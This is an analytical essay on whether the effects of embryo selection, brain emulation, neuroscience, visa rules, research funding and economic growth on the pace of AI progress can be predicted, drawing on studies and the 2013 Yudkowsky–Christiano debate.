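|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling | 33% | 9 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4% | 3 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, ceiling | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus, as reported by Freedom Bunker | 19% | 7 points |

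Nucleus's figure is above the sceptic's ceiling, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Nucleus checked its score against a 13-question reasoning test that takes a few minutes, then adjusted for the test's unreliability. Without the adjustment, its score would explain about 12% of the variation in test results. If the sceptic's 14% also came from short tests, the same adjustment would raise that ceiling to 23%, or about 8 points.

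Outsiders can't fully check the commercial scores. Researchers at another company that sells them found a similar accuracy in 4,642 pairs of siblings. The journal let them keep the algorithm secret, although one reviewer wanted to reject the paper for that reason. A week before Nucleus's launch, the advertising industry's watchdog told the company to stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The main American society of fertility doctors had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

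Parents can already buy tests that predict the IQ of embryos. Herasight is one of the companies that offer them, while Orchid Health predicts only health risks, according to WAER (2026). *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points when it launched, and *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* puts the price of such tests at up to $50,000. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) expects use to grow because parents want these traits, and suggests that governments consider banning the practice.

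The gain in children born would be smaller than any of these figures, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, the next may fail to implant, and many patients start with fewer than ten embryos. When Branwen included such losses, the 3-point gain from the best 2016 score fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. If the gain from Nucleus's score shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 7 points to between 1 and 1.6.

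### From embryos to AI researchers

The result of embryo selection is hard to predict for a single family. Karavani and colleagues calculate that, even on generous assumptions, a child selected from ten embryos would have about a one-in-four chance of a below-average IQ. This uncertainty matters less for a forecast about AI, because luck averages out over thousands of children.

The next link is from higher IQ to better research. *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cites evidence that even among students in the top 1% for mathematical ability, differences in ability predict later success at work. A small rise in average IQ also makes very high IQs much more common. If selection adds 5 points, a child becomes 2.8 times as likely to have an IQ above 145.

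Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for embryo selection. If 10% did, each year's births would include 18% more people with IQs above 145. But a research career lasts about 40 years, so a decade after the first of these cohorts started work, they would make up only a quarter of the workforce, and it would contain less than 5% more people with such IQs. If the effective number of AI researchers rose by the same percentage, which is a generous assumption, AI would improve about 2.5% faster under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. If only 1% of parents used selection, AI would improve 0.25% faster.

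Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, for reasons researchers still dispute. Raising the IQ of a tenth of children by 5 points would raise the average by half a point, which the earlier trend did in less than two years. If that trend made AI arrive sooner, its effect is very hard to separate from everything else that affected computing.

Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw more potential in iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Ten rounds would take about five years and, if each gained 7 points, add 70 in total. But later rounds would probably gain less as the useful variation ran out, and nobody knows whether the scores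 would still work so far outside the range of the people they were derived from.

Iterated selection would make the effect larger but wouldn't make it come sooner. Researchers first have to learn to make human sperm and eggs reliably from stem cells, and the children still have to grow up. A child conceived today is unlikely to be doing research before about 2050. If the technique takes another ten years to develop, the first people conceived with it would start doing research around 2060.

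An advocate of genetic enhancement argued in 2026 that making adults smarter, which some people hope would avoid this wait, probably isn't faster. Geneticists can learn from millions of existing people, whereas anyone testing a brain implant or a drug has to wait months or years for each result. Adult brains are also less able to reorganise themselves. The advocate thought an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might make the adult route faster.

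### Would abler people build AI sooner?

Bostrom argued in The Conversation that human enhancement would lead machines to overtake humans earlier, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still wanted enhancement to come first, because a more competent generation would manage the change better.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) was less sure that the benefits of iterated selection would outweigh the risks. It considered iterated selection one of the few techniques, besides brain emulation, that could enhance people enough to affect whether the first very capable AI is safe. A smarter humanity might also be wiser, but the additional talent might help AI capabilities more than safety, because safety research is harder to divide among many people. Another analysis from that period doubted that judgement keeps improving with IQ above about 140, which weakens the argument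 that smarter people would be wiser. A comment in *SRG 4* adds that smarter people can have more dangerous ideas.

Bostrom and MIRI disagree less about the pace of AI progress than they seem to. Both grant that more capable people would speed it up, and the open question is whether those people would handle AI well enough to make up for the faster progress. The direction of the effect on pace is in doubt only if more capable people choose to hold AI back, or if their presence gives others less reason to build it.

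The 2026 advocate argues that people with greatly enhanced intelligence might find ways to enforce a ban on dangerous AI research. The advocate also argues that companies justify building advanced AI by the benefits it will bring, so a credible plan for getting those benefits from smarter humans would weaken their case. The advocate doesn't expect this second effect to be large, since many developers mainly want money, power or status.

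| Path | Effect on the pace of AI | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Abler people do AI research | faster | about 2050 |
| Abler people restrain AI | slower | after 2050, once they have influence |
| The prospect of abler people weakens the case for AI | slower | now |

Only the last path avoids the wait for children to grow up, and it looks very weak. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year are unlikely to change their plans because some parents are choosing embryos. Whether the long-run effect speeds up or slows down AI progress depends on whether abler people mostly build AI or mostly restrain it. That depends on their values and institutions, which a polygenic score for IQ doesn't predict.

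Critics of the advocate's proposal mainly objected that it would take too long. If very capable AI arrives within 15 years, enhanced children will still be in school, and the advocate agrees that genetic enhancement would then be almost useless. One critic would rather work on AI safety directly and let a safe AI develop enhancement techniques later. The same critic worried that brilliant people with bad motives could be as dangerous as a badly designed AI, and proposed offering free enhancement only to people who also accept improvements in empathy or judgement, if these become possible.

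The advocate replies that nobody should be so confident about the dates. Suppose human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. If enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, the extra speed would prevent a disaster in the 5% of cases where AI arrives between those dates. With a 10% chance each year, it would prevent a disaster in only about 1% of cases. These figures are upper limits because they assume that enhanced people would eventually succeed and that AI arriving before then would always be a disaster.

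The same assumption gives a rough test of whether the lag is decisive. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival is about 2040, which is also Erdil's median for full automation. There is then a 28% chance that AI arrives more than 25 years from now, by which time the first selected children could be doing research. With a 10% chance each year, the chance of such a late arrival falls to 7%. On the AI Futures Project's dates, it is almost zero unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI down.

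A forecaster can therefore be confident that embryo selection won't noticeably affect AI before the late 2040s, however useful the scores turn out to be. This prediction is unusually safe for such a long causal chain because it depends mainly on how fast children grow up. After that, the first generation's effect would probably be small. Someone who expects AI to take until 2070 can conclude much less from the delay, and for them the important question is the direction of the effect, which remains unresolved.

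### Brain emulation and its by-products

Brain emulation has no fixed waiting period of this kind. In the procedure Bostrom's article describes, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them under microscopes. Software would trace the connections between the neurons, combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. This needs very advanced equipment but, Bostrom thought, no deep new theory.

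Bostrom expected work on brain emulation to affect AI long before it succeeded. A project that could not yet copy a person's mind might still produce a crude, distorted version of one. Even earlier, it would probably reveal some of the principles the brain uses, and programmers could use these to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from biology without copying it faithfully. Bostrom disliked this because people could build such a system without understanding it well. Funding emulation as a safer alternative to AI might therefore make AI arrive sooner.

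In the discussion in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Grace and Christiano disagreed about how sudden this effect would be. Grace compared brain emulation to stealing technology from a locked box, where getting better at picking locks yields nothing until the lock opens and then yields everything at once. Christiano replied that there are many stages between learning a principle from the brain and copying it in full, so AI would probably improve gradually as researchers learned more, and might make full emulation unnecessary. A sudden jump was still possible if scanners and computers became good enough while scientists still understood the brain poorly.

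AI has since advanced without needing detailed brain scans. Today's leading models are artificial neural networks, which are based on a very simplified idea of the neuron from the 1940s. Developers improved them with more compute, more data and better training methods. Bostrom was right that AI would advance a long way before anyone emulated a human brain, but the by-products of emulation research contributed little to that progress.

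Brain emulation remains far off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the task into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and simulating both. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring map alone also doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

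Biologists published a wiring map of a tiny worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and its influence since then gives some idea of how much such maps help AI. It has inspired a few experimental network designs but has had little visible influence on today's leading models. A mouse or human map may be more informative, because a worm has little intelligence to copy, so the available evidence can't show how large the effect of a better map would be.

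So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse. Tracing neurons through millions of images by hand would take far too long, so mapping teams rely on neural networks for most of it. If automated researchers arrive soon, they may well finish the mapping, and emulation could then have played no part in their development.

*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's book as saying that emulation and biological enhancement would both probably succeed after enough gradual progress, while the path to AI was less clear. That may still be true, but AI has advanced much faster than either, so knowing how a technology could be built is a poor guide to when it will be built.

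The direction of brain emulation's effect on AI is fairly predictable, since new knowledge of the brain is more likely to help AI developers than to hinder them. The effect has been close to zero so far but could jump if a brain map revealed something important. Its timing is the hardest part to predict. A working emulation of a human brain may arrive later than most forecasts for advanced AI, but the research could produce a useful by-product earlier, which a laboratory could try out within weeks.

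### Ideas from neuroscience

Neuroscience can also help AI without anyone trying to copy a brain, as it has before. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical switches. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used a similar idea in the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections.

The best-known later case began around 1960, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in experiments on cats that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in one small part of the view, and that other cells seem to combine their signals. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with the same arrangement. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related design, the convolutional network, to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2012 a much larger convolutional network won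 a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led much of the field to adopt neural networks.

Someone who predicted in 1962 that the cat experiments would help machines to see would have been right about the direction of the effect. They could hardly have known it would take 50 years, because the last step depended on huge collections of labelled photographs and on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games.

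The size of the contribution is uncertain even in hindsight. An object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so an engineer who had never heard of Hubel and Wiesel might have thought of using the same edge detector everywhere. If so, neuroscience brought convolutional networks forward by some unknown number of years. Counting citations wouldn't settle the question, because researchers can cite neuroscience as an analogy for a method they found another way.

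Ideas have also gone from AI to neuroscience. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' theories of how animals learn from rewards, which computer scientists turned into algorithms in the 1980s. One of these algorithms later helped to explain the brain, when neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine cells in monkeys behaved much like its error signal.

Bostrom's article listed three lessons for AI from the brain as of 2014: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it processes perceptions in layers. AI researchers were already using all three. Bostrom thought there might be a few more basic principles to discover, but much of what researchers have added since came from engineering. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most large language models, while working on machine translation.

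In 2017 Demis Hassabis and three colleagues at DeepMind wrote that neuroscientists and AI researchers were working together less than they used to, and argued that this was a mistake. The decline is understandable, because an AI researcher can test a hundred ideas on a benchmark in the time it takes to run one animal experiment, and doesn't need to know whether a brain uses any of them.

People still learn many things from far fewer examples than AI systems need, and AI could gain a lot if neuroscience discovered how. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a discovery that doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms. When effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a doubling equals about 2.6 months of growth. The average gain from a year of neuroscience is then about a day and a half, although in 49 years out of 50 there is no gain.

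Past cases support a forecast that neuroscience speeds AI up slightly on average, but they don't show when the next useful idea will arrive or how much it will help. The lag between a finding and its use in AI varies too much to predict the timing, since some findings waited decades for the right hardware and a new one could be in use within a month. The next useful idea might also be an old one, such as a finding from 1980 that nobody could use until a lab had enough compute to try it.

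## Do immigration, research funding and economic growth have predictable effects?

A useful idea speeds up AI only if somebody has the time and money to develop it. Governments affect both when they decide how many foreign researchers to admit and how much research to fund. Economic growth also helps, since a richer economy can spend more on research. More researchers and money should speed up progress, but companies, rival governments and researchers respond to such changes, sometimes in ways that cancel much of the effect.

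### Visa limits and jobs abroad

American companies hire skilled foreigners mainly on the H-1B visa. It lasts three years, and employers can renew it once. Universities and non-profit research labs can hire as many H-1B workers as they like, but the government caps the number of new visas for companies. In fiscal year 2004 the cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, and it has limited hiring ever since.

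Anyone forecasting the effect of that cut could reasonably have predicted either more jobs abroad or fewer. A company that couldn't bring an engineer over from India might employ one there instead. But immigrants help their employers set up offices in their home countries, so fewer immigrants might mean fewer jobs there.

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2019) uses a difference-in-differences comparison to test how a cut in the H-1B visa cap affected American multinationals. It ranks companies by how many H-1B workers they sought relative to their American workforce in 2001, when the cap was still too high to matter. Before the cut, foreign employment was fairly flat at both heavy users of the visas and companies that had sought none. Afterwards, it grew 27% more at the heavy users, which were also 6% more likely to start doing research in a new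 country.

Many of the heavy users were software companies, which might have expanded in India anyway. Glennon found similar results within industries, but a second test addresses this problem better. In 2007 and 2008 the government allocated visas by lottery, so which companies got fewer than they needed depended partly on luck. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary from a network of American economists, reports that companies created about 0.3 jobs abroad for each H-1B position they couldn't fill. In a revised version of the paper, Glennon (2020) put the figure at 0.4 for the average multinational and 0.9 for the most globalised ones. Many of the new jobs were in China, India and Canada, and research and development jobs were the most affected.

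Canada gained immigrants as well as offices. In *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy*, Brinatti and Guo (2024) studied a 2017 tightening of American visa rules that affected some groups of immigrants more than others. They found that it raised visa applications to Canada by 30% in 2018. Immigration.ca reports their estimate that Canada admitted 76,000 more college-educated immigrants over two years as a result, equal to about 2% of the workers in its high-skilled service industries.

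Visas seem to matter less for innovation than these movements suggest. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared companies that won and lost earlier visa lotteries. Each extra H-1B worker displaced about 1.5 other workers at the same company, and the effect on innovation was modest at most. A 2015 draft, *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration on Firms*, found no significant effect on patents even after eight years. This is good evidence about typical H-1B workers, but leading AI researchers are not typical, and AI labs often publish their best ideas or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

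### One country and the world

Suppose visa limits reduced the number of researchers at American AI labs by 5%. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, algorithms would improve 2.8% more slowly, so the labs would lose about ten days of algorithmic progress each year. The loss would fall to six days if they replaced 40% of the missing researchers at foreign offices, as the average multinational in Glennon's study did, and to one day if they replaced 90%, as the most globalised companies did.

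In all three cases, 5% fewer researchers work in the United States. A government that wants the research done in its own country therefore has good reason to care about a visa rule, even if it barely changes the pace of AI worldwide. The worldwide loss could be even smaller, because some of the researchers the labs don't rehire will work for other employers.

If researchers who leave the United States join Chinese labs, the gap between the two countries narrows, because the United States loses their work and China gains it. The effect on the worldwide pace of AI progress is less clear but probably negative, because Chinese labs have fewer chips for a researcher to run experiments on. So far most of the best-known researchers have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading AI researchers from China who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still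 at American institutions. That count mostly reflects the years before the latest restrictions, and it leaves out students who decided not to come.

### The $100,000 visa fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Predicting the fee's effect on AI would first have required predicting how courts would rule on it. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026) reports that a federal court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, a court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as an unauthorised tax, and an appeals court refused in July to restore it. Trump extended the fee for another year on 18 September. Twelve days later a court in California also blocked it, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation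 of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

The fee seems to have had a large effect while it lasted. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) cites White House figures showing that requests for H-1B workers who would need to apply at a consulate abroad fell by nearly 97%, and that the largest IT outsourcing companies registered 92% fewer applicants. However, the White House had a policy to defend, and some employers may only have been waiting for the courts to rule. The government also changed the visa lottery in December 2025, so the fee may not explain the whole fall among outsourcers.

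AI labs were probably much less exposed. The fee generally didn't apply to people already in the country on student visas, according to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026), and labs recruit many of their researchers from American universities. Labs can also afford the fee, since paying it a hundred times would cost $10 million, about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

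The new lottery may make it easier for AI labs to hire foreign researchers, even though it makes hiring foreigners harder in general. According to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026), an applicant at the highest of four wage levels now gets four entries, while one at the lowest level gets one. If a third of applicants win and the four levels are equally common, someone at the top has about a 49% chance and someone at the bottom about 16%, compared with 33% for both under the old lottery. AI labs pay very well, so most of their applicants should be near the top.

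The government has also proposed a fee that would apply to the labs' usual recruits. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for foreign students already in the country. Universities would be exempt. This fee would cost AI labs more than the 2025 one, but it would also drive poorer employers out of the lottery and leave more visas for the rest. Neither fee was in force in early December 2026.

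Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the big H-1B employers that have taken steps to expand in India, according to Gulf News. Someone who had read Glennon could have predicted this in September 2025, but could hardly have predicted how much AI research would move, because Glennon's estimates of 0.4 and 0.9 come from companies hiring all kinds of skilled staff nearly 20 years ago.

### Two large programmes and a small one

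Averages like these also treat researchers as interchangeable, and a few may not be. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born specialist in neural networks, left Pittsburgh for Toronto, partly because he disliked how much American AI research depended on military money. The American and Japanese governments were then spending heavily on AI. Canada spent very little, but it supported work on neural networks, the approach that succeeded.

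| Programme | Rough cost | What its planners expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | $400 million | Computers that reason, translate and understand speech | Working parallel machines that few people wanted |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States, 1983–93 | $1 billion | Self-driving military vehicles, an assistant for pilots and a battle-management system | Better parallel computers and speech recognition, but no intelligent machines of the kind promised |
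| Neural network programme, Canada, from 2004 | C$400,000–500,000 a year | A better understanding of how brains and machines learn to perceive | Its members helped to start the deep-learning boom |

Japan's trade ministry funded a project to build machines that would draw logical conclusions from stored facts, using many processors at once. Engineers built them, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the special hardware lost its advantage, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project probably had a larger effect abroad, where fear of Japanese competition helped persuade the American government to pay for the Strategic Computing Initiative and the British government to start its own programme. A forecaster who considered only what Japan would build would have missed the effect abroad.

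DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted its Strategic Computing programme to combine faster computers with AI software and demonstrate the result in three military projects. One was a self-driving vehicle, which could follow roads slowly but had trouble with shadows and changing light. The programme funded approaches that later lost out, but it also helped research on neural networks. In 1989 a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer a van that the programme had helped develop. In the late 1980s DARPA also considered a large neural network programme, but it funded a much smaller one.

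The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring Hinton to Toronto. It ended its first AI programme in the 1990s, then in 2004 agreed to support a small group of researchers led by Hinton, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Few other funders were interested in neural networks at the time. Hinton and two students later built the convolutional network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. By then CIFAR had spent roughly C$4 million on the programme, about 1% of the cost of Japan's project.

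The C$4 million was only one contribution to modern AI. Most of what the 2012 network needed, including its graphics chips and labelled photographs, came from elsewhere. Researchers in several countries had worked out its main methods in the 1980s. Hinton also had a university salary and other grants. The group drew attention in 2006 for training a network one layer at a time before training the whole, but this method turned out to be unnecessary, and the 2012 network didn't use it.

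Researchers elsewhere were close to the same breakthrough. In 2011 a team in Switzerland won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a convolutional network running on graphics chips. Neural networks would probably have become dominant without the Canadian programme, perhaps a year or two later. The programme's most plausible contribution was to keep a scattered group in touch and help it train students while the subject was unfashionable. Nobody can measure how many months this saved.

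Even if one small programme brought AI forward by a full year, a funder couldn't expect the same return from the next. Suppose a country pays for 500 such programmes at C$4 million each, and each has a one-in-500 chance of bringing a breakthrough forward by a year. On average one succeeds, and histories of the field will describe how much it achieved with C$4 million. But the country has spent C$2 billion in total, and the average programme has brought AI forward by less than a day.

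The judgement also depends on when it is made. In 1995, both large programmes and Canada's early support for AI looked like disappointments.

More funding for AI research will usually speed up AI progress, at least if enough researchers are available. If researchers are scarce, much of the money will go to higher salaries rather than more research, so funding has more effect in a country that also admits foreign researchers. Overpromising can also reduce later funding. When the AI systems of the 1980s fell short of expectations, governments and companies cut their support for much of the field.

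### Does growth favour unsafe AI?

Economic growth affects the supply of researchers, chips and money at once. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (June 2013), Yudkowsky asked whether this was bad news. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it improves itself. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on whether someone built Friendly AI before someone else built an unfriendly kind.

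Yudkowsky argued that safety work consists largely of deep insights, each of which depends on earlier ones, so extra people can't speed it up much. Developers of unsafe AI can combine many pieces that large teams build in parallel, and they also benefit more from raw computing power. Faster economic growth brings more people and more computers, so it should help unsafe AI more. Yudkowsky asked whether well-meaning people should avoid chances to speed up the economy, but he didn't propose slowing it down.

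Suppose that unsafe AI takes 200 person-years of work that any number of people can share, while safe AI takes ten insights that must come one after another, each taking one person a year and a half. If ten people work on unsafe AI, it will take 20 years, and safe AI will come first, after 15. If growth doubles the number of people in both fields, unsafe AI will take ten years but safe AI will still take 15, so unsafe AI will come first.

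Katja Grace accepted the other assumptions but thought growth has the opposite effect. Unless the population also grows, a richer economy has no more people than before, but each gets more done because better tools and services save time. If everyone in the example works twice as fast, unsafe AI takes ten years and the ten insights take seven and a half, so safe AI still comes first. Grace added that each researcher would accomplish more before a beginner took over, which should help work that is hard to divide.

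Paul Christiano endorsed this reply, though Yudkowsky had guessed he would reject it. Christiano told him that the argument probably had the sign of this particular effect wrong.

Whether Yudkowsky's or Grace's version fits better depends on where the growth comes from. AI labs have hired many more people since 2013, as Yudkowsky's version requires, but they did so because investors became excited about AI, not because the whole economy grew faster.

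The computer scientist Wei Dai reached Yudkowsky's conclusion by a different argument. In Dai's example, unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets ten a year, while safe AI needs 2,000 and gets one. Without economic growth, unsafe AI takes 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it takes about 36 (Dai rounded this to 35). Unsafe AI comes first in both cases, when only 100 of the 2,000 units for safe AI are done. But without growth there are 64 more years in which something else might change the odds, such as more people taking the danger seriously.

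Yudkowsky replied that the movement most likely to bring about such a change was growing faster than the economy. Another participant pointed out that this would favour slow growth only if the movement didn't grow much faster in a richer economy. With Dai's numbers, this can determine whether safe or unsafe AI comes first. Suppose safety work starts at one unit a year and grows by 15% a year regardless of the economy. It then finishes in about 40 years, well before unsafe AI in the stagnant economy but four years after it in the growing one. If the growing economy raises that rate to 20%, safety work finishes in about 32 years and safe AI comes first there too. The break-even rate is around 17.5%, and nobody in 2013 could have measured the growth of safety work that precisely.

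### From under 1% to better than even

Christiano objected more broadly that Yudkowsky's argument needed five separate claims to be true. Christiano gave each claim at most a 50% chance and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered with odds for most of them in the exchange under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. The table converts those odds to probabilities and treats the last one as exactly 10 to 1.

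| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The future depends mostly on whether AI is friendly | at most 50% | 83–91% |
| This will happen quite soon | at most 50% | not needed |
| Friendliness depends mostly on a theory of stable goals, and that theory is hard mainly because the work must go step by step | at most 50% for each half | 67–80% for both together |
| A little extra growth noticeably changes how far AI work happens in parallel | at most 50% | 91% |
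| All of them | below 1% | 51–66% |

Yudkowsky didn't multiply these odds, and regarded the list as an example of what was later called the multiple-stage fallacy. Dropping one claim and merging two others accounts for some of the difference between the totals. But the two also disagreed strongly about the remaining claims, especially about whether AI would determine the future.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were also partly answering different questions. Christiano focused on the size of the effect, and guessed that even if the whole story were true, 1% more economic activity in a single year would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplied by a 1% probability that the story is true, that is an expected loss of 0.00002%, which almost any other effect of growth would outweigh. Yudkowsky was more concerned with whether the effect was good or bad, and thought that a small harmful effect should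 decide the matter until somebody found a larger good one.

Christiano argued that growth speeds up what people are trying to do, such as improving education, science and government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world should therefore have fewer wars and accidents before it reaches any given technology. Yudkowsky asked how this would lead to safer AI in particular. Christiano suggested that better-educated people might correctly decide to delay a risky system, and Yudkowsky replied that faster growth would also give them less time to think. Neither persuaded the other, though Yudkowsky said the debate had led both him and Dai to question their original view.

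### A pace and a difference between two paces

None of these replies depended on denying that growth speeds up AI. The best challenge to that claim came from a commenter who noted that research is a tiny part of the economy, so the cause of a change in growth can matter more than the change itself. For example, a cold war between the United States and China might slow both economies while speeding up military AI. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for such a thing to happen. The claim that growth speeds up AI is therefore safest when whatever changes growth doesn't also change governments' and investors' interest in AI.

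Economic growth would probably have a small effect on AI progress. Yudkowsky asked readers to compare worlds with 4% and 1% annual growth. After ten years, the first economy would be 34% larger than the second. If its labs' compute were also 34% larger, the delay formula implies that its AI would be about five weeks ahead when effective compute grows 24-fold a year, or 11 weeks ahead when it grows fourfold. Swings in investors' enthusiasm for AI can easily matter more, as the recent surge in technology companies' capital spending suggests.

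It is much harder to predict whether economic growth speeds up AI progress more than safety work. Suppose a 1% larger economy speeds up each by between 0.5% and 1%. Both effects are then certainly positive, but the difference between them could be anything from half a percentage point in AI's favour to half a percentage point in safety's favour. Knowing that both are positive therefore doesn't help us work out which is larger.

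Visa limits, by contrast, affect the gap between American and Chinese progress more predictably than the worldwide pace. When a researcher moves from an American lab to a Chinese one, American progress slows and Chinese progress speeds up, so the gap almost certainly narrows. Whether worldwide progress speeds up or slows down depends on which change is larger. In general, a policy's effect on the gap between two countries is easy to predict when it speeds up one and slows the other, but hard to predict when it moves both in the same direction.

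Experience since 2013 supports only one half of Yudkowsky's comparison. As he expected, AI has benefited enormously from computing power and large teams. But much safety work now consists of experiments on existing models, such as testing them for deception or tracing how they reach their answers, and many people can run these at once with enough compute. If such experiments are what makes AI safe, growth may help safety about as much as it helps AI. Yudkowsky's worry that growth helps AI more than safety still applies if safety depends on a few deep insights that nobody has had yet.

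## What separates predictable chains from unpredictable ones?

Yudkowsky was right that growth would help AI, but whether it helps safety less is still unclear. Someone who has to act on a forecast like that needs to know in advance which parts of it to trust. The earlier cases suggest seven questions, and a forecaster can answer each of them at least roughly before anyone knows the outcome:

- Does the chain run through a bottleneck?
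- Can the people affected adapt or find substitutes?
- Does one path dominate, or do opposing paths nearly cancel?
- Is the lag short compared with the time left?
- Can anyone measure the intermediate steps?
- Are there comparable past cases?
- Is the forecast about sign and totals, or about exact size and particular actors?

### Scarcity and substitutes

A change in a bottleneck has an unusually direct effect on whatever depends on it. Suppose a country has enough electricity to run 100,000 AI chips and enough memory to build 110,000. A policy that cuts the electricity by 20% reduces the number of chips that can run to 80,000, but one that adds 20% raises it only to 110,000, because the memory runs out. Restricting a bottleneck has a more predictable effect than relieving it, because the next shortage limits the gain from relief. The prediction also depends on the bottleneck lasting until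 the policy takes effect.

Substitutes weaken this effect and can reverse it. In 1692 the philosopher John Locke urged the English Parliament to reject a bill that would have cut the maximum interest rate from 6% to 4%. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, he expected people to evade the law at the borrowers' expense, and credit to become scarcer wherever people obeyed it. The law would then have hurt the borrowers it was supposed to help. Locke predicted this without data on the new law, by asking who would lose money by complying and what else those people could do.

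In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave a more general account of why actions have unintended consequences. People may know too little about their situation, or assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects, or feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. A public prediction can also change what people do, so that it no longer comes true. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related point about statistical models. They are based on data about how people behaved under old rules, but new rules give people reasons to behave differently.

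Adaptation is easier to forecast when people have few alternatives. A careful reader of the October 2022 chip rules could have guessed that Nvidia would design a chip just under the limit. It was much harder to foresee how much Chinese labs would gain from distillation. Substitutes also take time to find and build, so a policy's effect in its first year is usually easier to forecast than its effect in its fifth.

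### Opposing paths and long lags

When two paths push in opposite directions, one has to be much larger before a forecaster can be sure of the sign of the net effect. If the forecaster knows the size of each path only to within a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the larger path has to be about five times the size of the smaller one for 95% confidence. With a factor of 3, it has to be 13 times the size.

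A chain of plausible links can still backfire. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) gives an example from climate policy: research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. In the intended chain, scientists learn whether it would work, politicians hear of the option, officials draw up plans, someone carries them out, the particles reflect sunlight and temperatures fall. But once politicians see spraying as a real option, they may do less to cut emissions, and the research could cause more warming. Even a small trial might weaken their resolve to cut emissions, so the size of this effect is hard to measure safely.

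Long lags make a policy's effects harder to predict, partly because the situation may change before the policy takes effect. Suppose AI has a constant yearly chance of taking over AI research, and even odds of doing so within five years. A policy with a one-year lag then has an 87% chance of taking effect before that happens. With a five-year lag the chance is 50%, and with a ten-year lag it is 25%. Long lags also give companies more time to adapt and later governments more time to repeal the policy. The only forecast they make easier is that the policy will have no effect before a certain date.

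### Measurements and precedents

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust when the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. A grid engineer may meet both conditions when predicting how long grid connections take, but nobody meets either when predicting how those times affect AI, so it is very useful to measure the steps in between.

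Past cases can improve a forecast even if nobody knows what will go wrong this time. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%. Someone planning a new railway can use these figures to raise the estimate.

Good precedents are harder to find for AI policy. In 2022 a forecaster could have looked at Cold War controls on selling computers to the Soviet Union, but Soviet scientists couldn't rent American computers over the internet. Relying on that precedent would have been the second mistake Merton described, assuming that what worked before will work again.

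### Totals, people and simultaneous discovery

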